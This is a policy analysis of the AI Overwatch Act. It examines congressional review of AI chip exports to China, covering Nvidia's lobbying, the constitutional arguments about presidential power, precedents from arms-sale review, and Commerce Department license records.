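The administration has made the same kind of objection to other legislation. In July 2026 the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) objected to parts of the House version of the annual defense bill. One section would make the Pentagon send Congress plans 60 days before changing a geographic combatant command, one of the headquarters that run American forces in a region. The office wrote that this infringed on the president's role as commander in chief. Mast's bill also requires notice and a waiting period, but for commercial exports,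 over which the Constitution gives Congress power, so the objection is harder to make against his bill.

The two arguments for the administration's policy are also in tension. If selling chips mainly hurts Huawei and makes China dependent, permission to buy them is not much of a concession to Beijing. Beijing's willingness to give something up for that permission would suggest that the chips probably help China more than Sacks says. Both arguments could be true to some extent, because Chinese AI companies want the chips while Huawei would rather not face the competition. But treating the chips as a concession weakens the White House's claim that selling them is good for the United States even if Beijing gives nothing in return.

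### The reversals of 2025

In 2025 the administration blocked H20 sales and then allowed them, and Trump refused China a reduced Blackwell chip a month before offering it the H200. Critics took this as evidence that nobody was following a plan. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the approach "haphazard and transactional" in *Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025). He agreed with part of Sacks's theory, writing that the contest with China would come down to whose ecosystem the world adopts, but he objected to how the administration made its decisions.

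Sacks replied in July that the H20 sales would help the United States compete with Huawei. New information could explain part of the change. The research firm SemiAnalysis published an analysis of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 on April 16, a week after the government restricted the H20. But officials may have already known about Huawei's progress, and the trade talks with China had also advanced by July.

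The H200 decision looks more like a compromise than the result of a technical standard. Nvidia had been pressing to sell China a version of Blackwell, and some officials saw the H200 as a middle course, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

A defender could answer that reversals are normal in bargaining, since negotiators need concessions to trade. Khawam argues that these reversals helped Beijing, because it could turn down the H20 after July and press for better chips. Trump had offered better chips by December. That sequence does not prove that Beijing's pressure worked, but it is hard to present as an American success.

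By September 2026 Democrats were making a broader charge. Senator Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". White House spokesman Kush Desai replied in Roll Call that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas, and that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Nvidia could sell some chips to China under Biden, but Trump approved a far stronger chip than the H20. In his statement, Desai did not address the charge that the controls had become negotiable.

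### Sacks's later role and the administration's stance

Sacks stepped down as AI czar two months after the committee vote, saying he had used up the 130 days that a special government employee may work in any 12 months. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations to the president but does not run policy. Reuters reported that he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework. The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, and the members include Jensen Huang, according to The Daily Signal. Huang's company, Nvidia, gained the most from Sacks's export policy.

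In June, Axios reported that Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement and that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing his policies, according to a summary in AInauten's *Inside the White House's AI power center*. That month Sacks was still warning against overregulation. He estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Mast could use the same estimate to argue for withholding chips, because a short lead is easier to lose.

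The administration appears never to have taken a formal public position on the bill, and there is no clear sign that its view changed when Sacks left. In January the White House did not answer questions about the bill, yet Mast credited the administration with technical help on the rewritten text. In July *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presented the Senate version as writing Trump's own chip restrictions into law, which made it awkward for the White House to call the measure an attack on him. A week later the Office of Management and Budget's objections to the House defense bill did not mention chip exports. That omission is weak evidence of consent, because Banks had put his measure in the Senate's bill.

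The administration's export policy became stricter in late 2026. After the November rule on overseas data centers, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that controls would be "tightened up" if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). He was describing executive action, which is compatible with opposing a larger role for Congress. Trump still sided with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying "We have to let him get back to business," as Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 1 in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*.

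## Nvidia's case against the bill

Nvidia gives much the same reasons as Sacks for selling chips to China. But it earns money on each sale and answers to shareholders, so its aims only partly match the White House's. It has also spent more effort trying to keep limits on chip sales out of the annual defense bill than publicly explaining its objections to Mast's proposal.

### The January statement

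In a January statement to Axios, Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo accused critics of helping foreign competitors "on U.S. entity lists" and defended "vetted and approved" sales as "supporting real jobs for real Americans". American companies need a license to supply foreign organizations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Huawei. Rizzo's accusation is therefore a shorter version of Sacks's argument about Huawei.

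Rizzo's second point works better against people who want no sales at all than against Mast. Commerce already vets each sale and would still do so under the bill, which adds certifications and a 30-day wait for Congress. If vetting makes the sales acceptable, Nvidia needs to explain why more vetting would be harmful. Rizzo could have argued that the wait would drive away customers or that officials would never sign the certifications, but he made neither argument in his statement.

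Rizzo gave no figure for the jobs. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the American jobs are mainly in design, sales and testing. How many of them rely on sales to China depends partly on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. During a shortage, Nvidia could sell the chips to other buyers and lose little. If it had plenty, sales to China would bring in extra revenue without delaying American orders. Nvidia therefore cannot fully claim both that the bill would cost it a great deal and that its chips are in short supply. However, American companies waiting for Blackwell might not want the H200, which is an older chip.

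Nvidia publicly accepts that it needs licenses to sell chips to China. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes Huang defending licensed access to China, partly to preserve American influence there. Mast therefore went too far when he told Axios that the industry would "do their best to intimidate" and did not want "anything to prevent them from selling chips to China".

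### Where Nvidia and the White House differ

Like Sacks, Huang fears that export limits would give Huawei a protected market, and he wants to spread American technology. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his first principle was that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology".

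Huang differs from Sacks and Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on how good the chips for China should be. Sacks and Lutnick defended the sales by saying that China was not getting the best chips. Huang's second principle was that America should have the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. This gives Americans priority but does not rule out selling the same chips to China later. In 2025 Nvidia pressed to sell China a version of Blackwell, but Trump refused.

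Huang is also more conciliatory toward China. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said "competitors are still able to collaborate" at a Korea Society gala on September 29, 2026, and called for communication to limit harm from AI. Trump had rejected joint safety arrangements with China.

The president's freedom to decide is also useful to the White House in a way it isn't to Nvidia. Trump can bargain by offering chips or withholding them, but Nvidia benefits only when he offers them. The costliest decision on China that Nvidia has reported was the H20 license requirement of April 2025, which the executive branch imposed without a vote in Congress. A fixed law would at least have let the company plan. Nvidia's preference for leaving the decision with the administration therefore makes most sense as a bet on Trump, who has usually ended up allowing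 sales.

Some Republicans discount whatever Huang says on the subject. "I don't consider him to be an objective, credible source," Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told reporters in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*. Kennedy said he did not blame Huang for wanting more money but would not go to him for advice on selling technology to China. Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims but does not make the argument about Huawei wrong.

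### How much money is at stake

China brought Nvidia far more revenue before the 2025 limits than it has since. Without the license requirement, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025, which would have been 15 percent of its revenue. That may overstate normal demand, because Chinese buyers had reason to stock up if they expected new limits. Bloomberg's analysts thought the H200 might bring in $10 billion a year if Beijing let the chips in. That is $2.5 billion a quarter, about a third of the H20 figure.

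H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so Mast's bill would take little from the company's current sales. Mills reported that the research firm Bernstein projected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from roughly 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50 percent. Nvidia can cite this as evidence that Huawei gains when American chips are missing. But Bernstein projected that fall for a year when Washington was willing to license the H200, so American permission was not enough for Nvidia to keep its share of the market.

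There are still signs of demand. In late September 2026, China's industry ministry reportedly asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia chip for professional workstations. The AI Overwatch Act covers chips designed or marketed for data centers, so a true workstation chip would probably fall outside it.

Nvidia has more to lose in later years because the bill limits Blackwell and newer chips. If Beijing changed its mind in 2028, Nvidia might have only H200-generation chips to offer. But the bill would also make it easier for American cloud companies to install Nvidia's chips in most other countries. That could bring Nvidia some extra orders, although Microsoft and Amazon already buy its chips in bulk.

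### Lobbying against two defense bills

Nvidia's campaign began with the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, said he was "very suspicious" of the company's opposition, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*. Senior members of both parties cosponsored the bill, including Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons.

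On December 3, 2025, Huang met Trump and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, Fortune (2025) reported. The committee's Democrats were not invited. Huang told reporters at the Capitol that he wanted American companies to have "the best and the most and first", but he criticized the bill that would have required this, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*.

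Nvidia can consistently support the bill's aim and oppose the bill if it already serves American customers first, as it says it does. The law would then change little about who gets the chips, but Nvidia's competitors could read the terms it had to publish for each planned sale, and Nvidia's Chinese customers would have to wait while American buyers decided. The bill's supporters could answer that without a law, American buyers have to trust Nvidia to serve them first.

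Negotiators dropped the measure within days. Warren said a year later that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions" and had won another year without new restrictions. Congress did not pass any, but Banks said in March 2026 that Commerce had incorporated much of the GAIN AI Act into the January rule on the H200. He said Congress still needed to put it into law (Sen. Banks's office, 2026).

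Huang kept meeting Republicans privately in 2026. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren complained that he had found time for a private dinner with Republican senators but not "even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public". She wanted to know whether he had lobbied them to kill bipartisan bills on chip sales.

By September, Nvidia was targeting Mast's bill itself, which senators had put into their version of the new defense bill in July. Politico reported on September 29 that Nvidia and AMD had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials, according to Mills. The two competitors wanted the administration to press lawmakers to remove or soften the AI Overwatch Act and changes to the Chip Security Act, a separate measure against chip smuggling. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip industry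 and cut American companies off from a large market.

Going through the White House made sense because the White House had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. This route also gave Huang an advantage over the bill's supporters, because he saw Trump often. He and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Warren had written to Trump on September 22, asking him to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table during Xi's visit.

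The Information Technology Industry Council sided with the chipmakers, but the industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI both came to support limits on China's access to chips.

Democrats say Nvidia also bought influence with donations. Senator Chris Van Hollen questioned Huang at the December 2026 hearing, and Huang said he believed Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. He denied paying $1 million for a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and said he had been invited because he was in the state to receive an award, according to a transcript by Decoding Fox News. Van Hollen also raised a $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom, but Huang did not address it in his answer.

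These sums are tiny beside the billions Nvidia hoped to earn in China, but they do not show that it bought a policy. The administration stopped H20 sales about three months after the inauguration. The evidence of personal access is stronger. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee that Trump called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive in 2026, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

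### What Huang told the Senate in December 2026

When Huang finally testified in public, on December 3, the senators mostly asked about smuggling and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. The hearing was officially about export controls, and the chairman, Tim Scott, opened it by asking whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

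Scott also told Huang that three Republican senators, McCormick, Banks and Pete Ricketts, had export control proposals that belonged in the defense bill, and said he hoped Huang would be "full throated" in supporting some of them. He then changed the subject without waiting for an answer, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

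Huang's written testimony does not mention any bill, but its principles overlap with the aims of the GAIN AI Act and the original text of Mast's bill, both of which Nvidia had fought.

| What Huang said he supports | GAIN AI Act | AI Overwatch Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Americans get the most advanced chips first | American buyers could claim chips before a sale to an arms-embargoed country | Commerce must certify that a sale will not reduce the supply for Americans |
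| America can get more chips than any other country | No direct requirement | Commerce must certify that a sale will not harm the American lead in computing power |
| The world's AI runs on American technology | China could buy only what American buyers left | Exports by American cloud companies become easier, but sales to China become harder |

Banks sponsored both the GAIN AI Act and the Senate version of Mast's bill, so a claim that Nvidia had come to support "his" bill could refer to either one. Huang's call for Americans to get chips first matches the purpose of the GAIN AI Act, but it was not a change of mind, because he had said the same in December 2025 while opposing that act. He also did not endorse the AI Overwatch Act in his testimony, and Nvidia had been trying to get that act out of the defense bill only two months earlier.

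Van Hollen pressed Huang on what he meant by "first", asking why Nvidia had supplied Megaspeed while American companies were clamoring for the same chips. Huang replied that America is a large part of the world's computing market but "doesn't represent 100%" of it. On this view, Nvidia can put Americans first and still sell abroad while some American customers wait. The stricter GAIN AI Act would have denied a license to sell to China to any company with a backlog of American orders.

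Banks was not reassured, and in an interview that evening he accused Huang of dismissing warnings about national security (PBS News, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). Huang had partly conceded that point, writing that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" Nvidia's place in geopolitics and that no company could stop smuggling alone. He promised to work more closely with the government and listed the company's own measures, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on national security and export controls, and software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips.

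Those measures mostly address chips that reach China illegally, while Mast's bill mainly covers chips that Commerce has agreed to let Nvidia sell there. Better policing by the company would therefore not settle whether Congress should review those sales. On that question, Huang wrote only that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia must comply. Congress is part of the government, so his statement is not an argument for leaving the decision to Commerce.

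## Would the bill take chip decisions away from the president?

In January 2026 Huang argued for leaving chip exports to the Commerce Department. Model Republic, citing Punchbowl News, quoted him as saying that "export control has been assigned to Commerce for good reason" and that one enforcer in government was "plenty". Mast's bill would leave enforcement with Commerce. Congress gave Commerce that job through the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), so Congress can change the terms. This is the main weakness in the claim, common in January posts on X, that the bill would strip Trump of constitutional authority.

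### Where the president's power over exports comes from

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive branch, which can judge individual shipments faster than a legislature can. Khawam counts four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949, each of which revised the president's goals, procedures and limits. The Commerce Department uses this delegated power when it grants or refuses a chip license, and a law that narrows the delegation takes back some of the power Congress gave the president.

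A month after the committee approved Mast's bill, the Supreme Court rejected a broad claim of presidential power over trade. Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the justices ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act gives the president no authority to do so. The government had argued that the case was fundamentally about the president's power in foreign affairs and national emergencies, according to The Daily Signal. Rice explains in *The Supreme Court Draws the Line at Trump's Tariffs* that Chief Justice John Roberts treated the dispute as a question of who controls the taxing power, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

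That ruling concerned taxes and the meaning of one statute, so it settles nothing about chip licenses. But it suggests that a foreign-policy purpose does not by itself give the president a power that the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as the power to regulate foreign commerce.

### The best constitutional argument for the president

Many of the posts invoked Trump's role as commander in chief. This is the weaker argument, because that role covers command of the armed forces, not licenses for Nvidia to sell chips to a Chinese cloud company. The bill would also leave Trump free to keep chips from an enemy.

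The argument from foreign affairs is better. Only the president can negotiate with other governments. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), a case about arms sales to South America, the Supreme Court called him the nation's "sole organ" in international relations. A White House lawyer could argue that chip sales to China are now part of a negotiation with a rival power, and that the president must be able to make an offer in private and then deliver on it. Mast's bill would require him to tell Congress about some offers in advance and would forbid others.

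However, the president in *Curtiss-Wright* was enforcing an arms ban that Congress had authorized. Courts defer much less to a president who acts against a statute. In 1952, when the Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" in such cases. To win in court, Trump would need a power over exports that belongs to him alone. The bill would still let him negotiate, but it would limit what he could promise without Congress, as the Constitution already does for treaties and spending.

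Supporters of the bill also point to the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), on which it is modeled. Khawam notes that in 50 years no court has struck down the AECA's procedure for blocking sales. This helps their case but doesn't settle it, because Congress has never used the procedure to stop a sale, so no president has needed to challenge it.

### Why Congress needs a law to block a sale

Congress originally gave itself an easier way to stop arms sales. A 1974 law let Congress block a sale worth $25 million or more by passing a concurrent resolution within 20 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022). A concurrent resolution needs a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president, so he could not veto it. Congress extended the deadline to 30 days in 1976.

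The Supreme Court undermined this method in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about an immigration law that let one chamber of Congress overturn a decision by the executive branch. The Court held that a measure has legal force only if Congress sends it to the president to sign or veto. In February 1986 Congress therefore changed the arms-sale law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Mast's bill copies this version. Because the president can veto an attempt to overrule him, the bill's review procedure is constitutionally sound but weak.

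By May 2022 members of Congress had introduced 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions against arms sales. Khawam puts the total by 2026 at about 300, and none of them blocked a sale. One joint resolution became law in 1985 and led President Ronald Reagan to postpone a major sale to Jordan, but the Congressional Research Service does not count that as blocking the sale.

Vetoes explain only part of this record. Before *Chadha*, a simple majority in each chamber could block a sale, yet only one concurrent resolution reached a floor vote in both. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar planes and other equipment to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate backed Reagan 52 to 48 after he made written commitments about the sale. Members of Congress were apparently reluctant to stop a president's arms sale even when he could not veto the decision.

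Since 1986, presidents have vetoed several resolutions that both chambers had passed. In each case below, the Senate failed to override the veto.

| Year | Proposed export | Votes to block it | Senate vote to override | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Missiles to Saudi Arabia | Senate 73–22, House 356–62 | 66–34 | 67 |
| 1989 | Fighter jet technology to Japan | Senate voice vote, House 241–168 | 66–34 | 67 |
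| 2019 | Bomb parts and technology to Saudi Arabia and others | Senate 53–45, House 238–190 | 45–40 | 57 |
| 2019 | Bomb fuze technology to Saudi Arabia | Senate 53–45, House 237–190 | 46–41 | 58 |
| 2019 | Missile and bomb support to the United Arab Emirates | Senate 51–45, House 238–190 | 45–39 | 56 |

### The 1986 missile sale to Saudi Arabia

Less than three months after changing the law, Congress voted to block an arms sale and nearly succeeded. On April 8, 1986, Reagan formally proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, 200 Stinger launchers and 600 Stinger reloads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). The package was worth $354 million. The Stingers were the most controversial part because one person can fire a Stinger at an aircraft from the shoulder.

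The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 on May 6, and the House followed by 356 to 62 the next day. Both majorities were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported that opponents expected to override one and make this the first major arms sale Congress had ever stopped.

Reagan vetoed the resolution on May 21, but in a letter to Senator Bob Dole, the majority leader, he promised to drop the Stingers from the sale and to notify Congress again if the Saudis renewed their request for them (Reagan, 1986). The White House hoped this would win the 34 senators it needed to sustain the veto, according to JTA's *Reagan Vetoes Congressional Resolution Rejecting the Arms Sale to Saudi Arabia*. Two days before the vote, Reagan (1986) argued that an override would "seriously undermine our foreign policy objectives" across the region.

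On June 5, 1986, the Senate voted 66 to 34, one vote short of the two-thirds needed to override Reagan's veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arms OKd by 1 Vote in Senate* (1986) reported that Reagan went ahead with the $265 million sale of Sidewinder and Harpoon missiles to Saudi Arabia.

Congress had changed what the Saudis received, even though it lost. The Congressional Research Service says strong opposition has also affected the timing and content of other sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing some. An administration that wanted to sell H200s to a Chinese company might likewise reduce the number of chips or choose a less controversial buyer to keep enough senators on its side.

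The bill would also allow Congress little time to act. The Reagan dispute lasted 58 days from his formal proposal to the final vote. Under Mast's bill, Commerce could issue a chip license after 30 days, even if Congress was still arguing over a veto.

### Could a Democratic House "veto" or "greenlight" chip sales?

Under the bill, Congress would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override Trump's veto and block a sale he wanted, so he could save the sale with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. Several of the January posts nevertheless warned that the bill would give Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, a veto over Trump's China strategy.

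If Democrats won a bare House majority of 218 seats, they would need 72 Republicans to join them. Blocking a sale would also require the Senate, where a party with 50 seats would have to win over 17 senators from the other side.

A resolution blocking a sale could pass with simple majorities if the president signed it. But a president who opposed the sale would not need a resolution, because his Commerce Department could refuse the license.

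The claim that Jeffries could "greenlight" sales to China is wrong. Neither the December text nor Mast's June amendment lets Congress, or one chamber of it, approve a license. Only Commerce can issue one. If the House did nothing during the 30 days, a sale could go ahead, but only because Trump's own administration had proposed it.

The posts could have made the weaker claim that a Democratic House could use the information it received about each sale to hold hearings, embarrass the administration and bargain over other legislation. It could also try to put a ban on a particular sale into a spending bill that the president was reluctant to veto. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can already block an arms sale by passing an ordinary law at any time before the buyer receives the goods. Mast's bill would make these existing powers more useful because members would learn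 what Commerce planned to sell and to whom. Khawam thinks this would force the administration to spend political capital on every controversial sale.

### Where the bill would tie the president's hands

The objection that the bill takes decisions away from the president is strongest for the restricted chips, such as Blackwell. A president who wanted to sell H200s to China would need only 34 senators to keep Congress from blocking the sale. But Blackwell sales would stay banned unless Congress changed the law, which takes a majority in both chambers and usually 60 senators to end debate.

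The ban also has no waiver. Khawam notes that Section 40 of the AECA forbids munitions exports to state sponsors of terrorism, but the president can waive that ban if he tells Congress that a sale is "essential to the national security interests of the United States". Mast's bill would therefore leave the president less discretion over the chips it restricts than he has over weapons for those states.

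Khawam defends the lack of an emergency waiver. He argues that no plausible emergency would require the United States to rush advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran, and that a waiver would only help an administration avoid oversight. Recent arms sales give Congress some reason to worry. In 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency to push through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Biden administration later used the same power for Ukraine and Israel, and in March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio used it for sales to Israel, the Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait.

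A diplomatic emergency is a harder case than a military one. Suppose China cut off exports of minerals that American factories needed, and offered to resume them at once in return for a limited number of Blackwell chips. The president might think that a good bargain, but under the bill he could not make it without a new law. Many of the bill's supporters would say they want to prevent exactly this kind of trade. Even so, the bill would take real power away from the president, and the White House's complaint about that is fair.

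The bill would also cancel licenses that Commerce had already granted, including any that Trump had offered China as part of a deal. For arms sales, the Congressional Research Service warns that canceling a signed contract can damage relations with the buyer's country and leave the US government having to pay for breaking it. The financial risk to the government is smaller for chips because Nvidia is the seller. During the freeze that followed, the June amendment would make Commerce deny each new application within one business day, too soon to judge it on its merits. But the administration could end the freeze by submitting the required strategy, so the freeze would restrict Trump less than the ban would.

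The two-year lock on the thresholds would last longer. Commerce could still be stricter by refusing licenses, so the lock would mainly prevent it from allowing sales of more powerful chips. Khawam thinks a lock due to end around the time Trump leaves office "telegraphs distrust and invites resistance".

After the lock expired, the president would regain much of his control. The heads of the agencies that must approve a change work for him, and Commerce would consult congressional committees but would not need their consent.

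### The satellite precedent

Supporters can cite the 1998 law that moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department. It reversed an executive decision to relax controls, as Mast's bill would. The law is good evidence that Congress can overrule a president on commercial exports.

But the satellite law is a weaker precedent for the Blackwell ban. It changed which of the president's officials made the decision, since the State Department also works for him. Mast's bill would not let any of them approve a restricted chip. Section 40 is the closer comparison, although it has a waiver.

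An earlier satellite case is more relevant to the H200 review because Congress treated a commercial product as it would an arms sale. In September 1988, a member of the House introduced a joint resolution under the AECA to stop an export of commercial communications satellites to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's fact sheet. The review prompted three subcommittees to hold hearings on the export, but it did not produce the votes to stop it, and the resolution went no further.

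### What the bill cannot copy from arms sales

Khawam argues that the formal 30-day review is mostly a backstop, and that Congress does its more useful work earlier, through the State Department's informal notices and the committees' holds. No law requires the notices or the holds. The Defense Department began giving early notice after sending a letter in February 1976, and the State Department set up the present system in 2012.

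The executive branch and the congressional committees have both had reasons to keep this practice going. It lets the executive branch deal with objections before they become a public quarrel that offends the buyer, and it gives Congress less reason to pass stricter laws. It also lets the committees change a sale without winning a floor vote.

A hold is the closest thing in arms sales to the Democratic veto that the posts described, and a Democrat in the minority can place one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, placed a hold on arms for the United Arab Emirates, which faced accusations of arming one side in Sudan's civil war. The Trump administration went ahead anyway, according to the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*. In February 2025, the administration had also bypassed a hold on $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. A hold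 has no legal force, so Congress's only formal way to block the sales was a joint resolution, which Trump could veto.

Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips. Arms-sale review works when both branches want it to, but Mast designed his bill to constrain an administration that disagrees with it. Commerce would have little reason to give the committees early notice or to wait for them. Congress might then have to either let sales through without studying them properly or block them on incomplete information.

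Writing holds into the bill would not solve this. Khawam thinks it would probably be counterproductive, because the custom depends on being voluntary and confidential. It could also be unconstitutional. If one committee chairman could legally stop a license, Congress would be overruling the executive without passing a law, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Chadha*.

The bill would reduce the problem somewhat, because Commerce would have to explain each sale to the committees at the start of the 30 days. If Commerce proposed to approve all of the roughly 100 extra applications it expected each year, at a steady pace, the committees would have about eight under review at any time. Their staff could probably study that many, though they would still need Commerce to answer their questions.

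### Review or a fixed ban?

Khawam would prefer review for Blackwell chips as well, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. He argues that a ban reflects what Congress thinks of a threat at one moment and can remain in force through inertia long after the reasons for it have weakened. The AECA has lasted through 50 years of changing foreign relations partly because it sets out a process without fixing the result. Review would also let an administration avoid a public defeat by quietly withdrawing a sale after learning that Congress objected.

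A determined president would defeat review by ignoring a hold, waiting 30 days and vetoing any resolution, and he would need only a third of one chamber to support him. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations would go further and ban the export of all AI chips to China. Khawam concedes that his proposal needs an administration that accepts oversight as legitimate, and that the bill's drafters probably concluded they could not count on one. The holds that Trump bypassed in 2025 support their judgment. For Blackwell chips, review alone would leave the decision largely with the president.

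*Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) proposes that Congress should have to pass a joint resolution of approval before an arms sale can go ahead. Another option is to apply the same rule to chips. A president could then still sell Blackwell chips to China if he had a defensible case, but he would first have to persuade a majority in each chamber.

| Rule for a chip sale | If Congress does nothing | What a president who wants the sale needs |
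|---|---|---|
| Current law | Commerce can issue the license | No votes in Congress |
| Review, as Mast proposes for H200s | Commerce can issue the license after 30 days | 34 senators or 146 representatives, to sustain a veto |
| Approval, as Giroti proposes for arms | The sale cannot go ahead | A majority in each chamber for that sale |
| Ban, as Mast proposes for Blackwell | Commerce must deny the license | A new law changing the ban |

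Giroti's system would take more power from the president than Mast's review does, because either chamber could stop a sale by not voting to approve it. If Congress adopted that system for chips, a Democratic House really would have the veto that the January posts warned about.

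## What chip sales do for China and for the United States

The effects of chip sales on China and the United States determine how much it matters who decides on those sales. The newest evidence is the license records that Mast made public on November 19, 2026, which show whom the Commerce Department allowed to buy the chips but not what happened to the chips afterward.

### The license records

The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps license applications secret, but it lets Congress disclose them when secrecy would harm the national interest. Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to use that power. According to its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025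 through May 2026 and included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest buyers.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Named by the committee as a Chinese military company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
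| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed | Yes |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed | Yes |

These approvals add up to 572,000 chips. The remaining 308,000 or so were for other buyers.

In January, Mast accused Nvidia of fighting to sell "millions" of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". The records show that Commerce cleared both companies as buyers, but they offer less support for "millions". The 3.4 million chips came from two chipmakers and were for all buyers, and Commerce approved 225,000 for Alibaba and Tencent.

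The four companies on the Pentagon's 2026 list received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Some of them joined the list only after Commerce had cleared their licenses, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent was on the list by early March, when Khawam gave it as an example. It was approved for 150,000 chips, or 17 percent of the total.

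Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the 31 percent "astonishing". He spoke of chips "sent to China", but Commerce's tables, dated May 11, mark them "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few".

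The records also don't show military use, so they don't help prove or disprove Mast's broader claim that whatever China buys for civilian use also serves its military.

McGuire also questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review, and some details of the records support him. Seven of the nine approvals that EconoTimes lists are for exactly 75,000 chips. That looks like a standard allowance for each buyer from each chipmaker, which Tencent and ByteDance could double by buying from both. If Commerce had set the amounts according to each buyer's ties to the military, Tencent would probably not have been allowed as many chips as ByteDance. The committee also said that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, which would make the rating useless for telling risky buyers from safe ones.

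Mast said Nvidia's applications listed two suspected "smuggling fronts", Maginfra and New Matrix, and called both "fake companies". The New York Times had reported that their offices were empty and that they had ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast said "if BIS approved" sales to them, but Reuters had reported in July that Commerce had cleared Maginfra to buy H200s. If both reports are right, Commerce licensed a buyer that it might have identified as a front by visiting its office.

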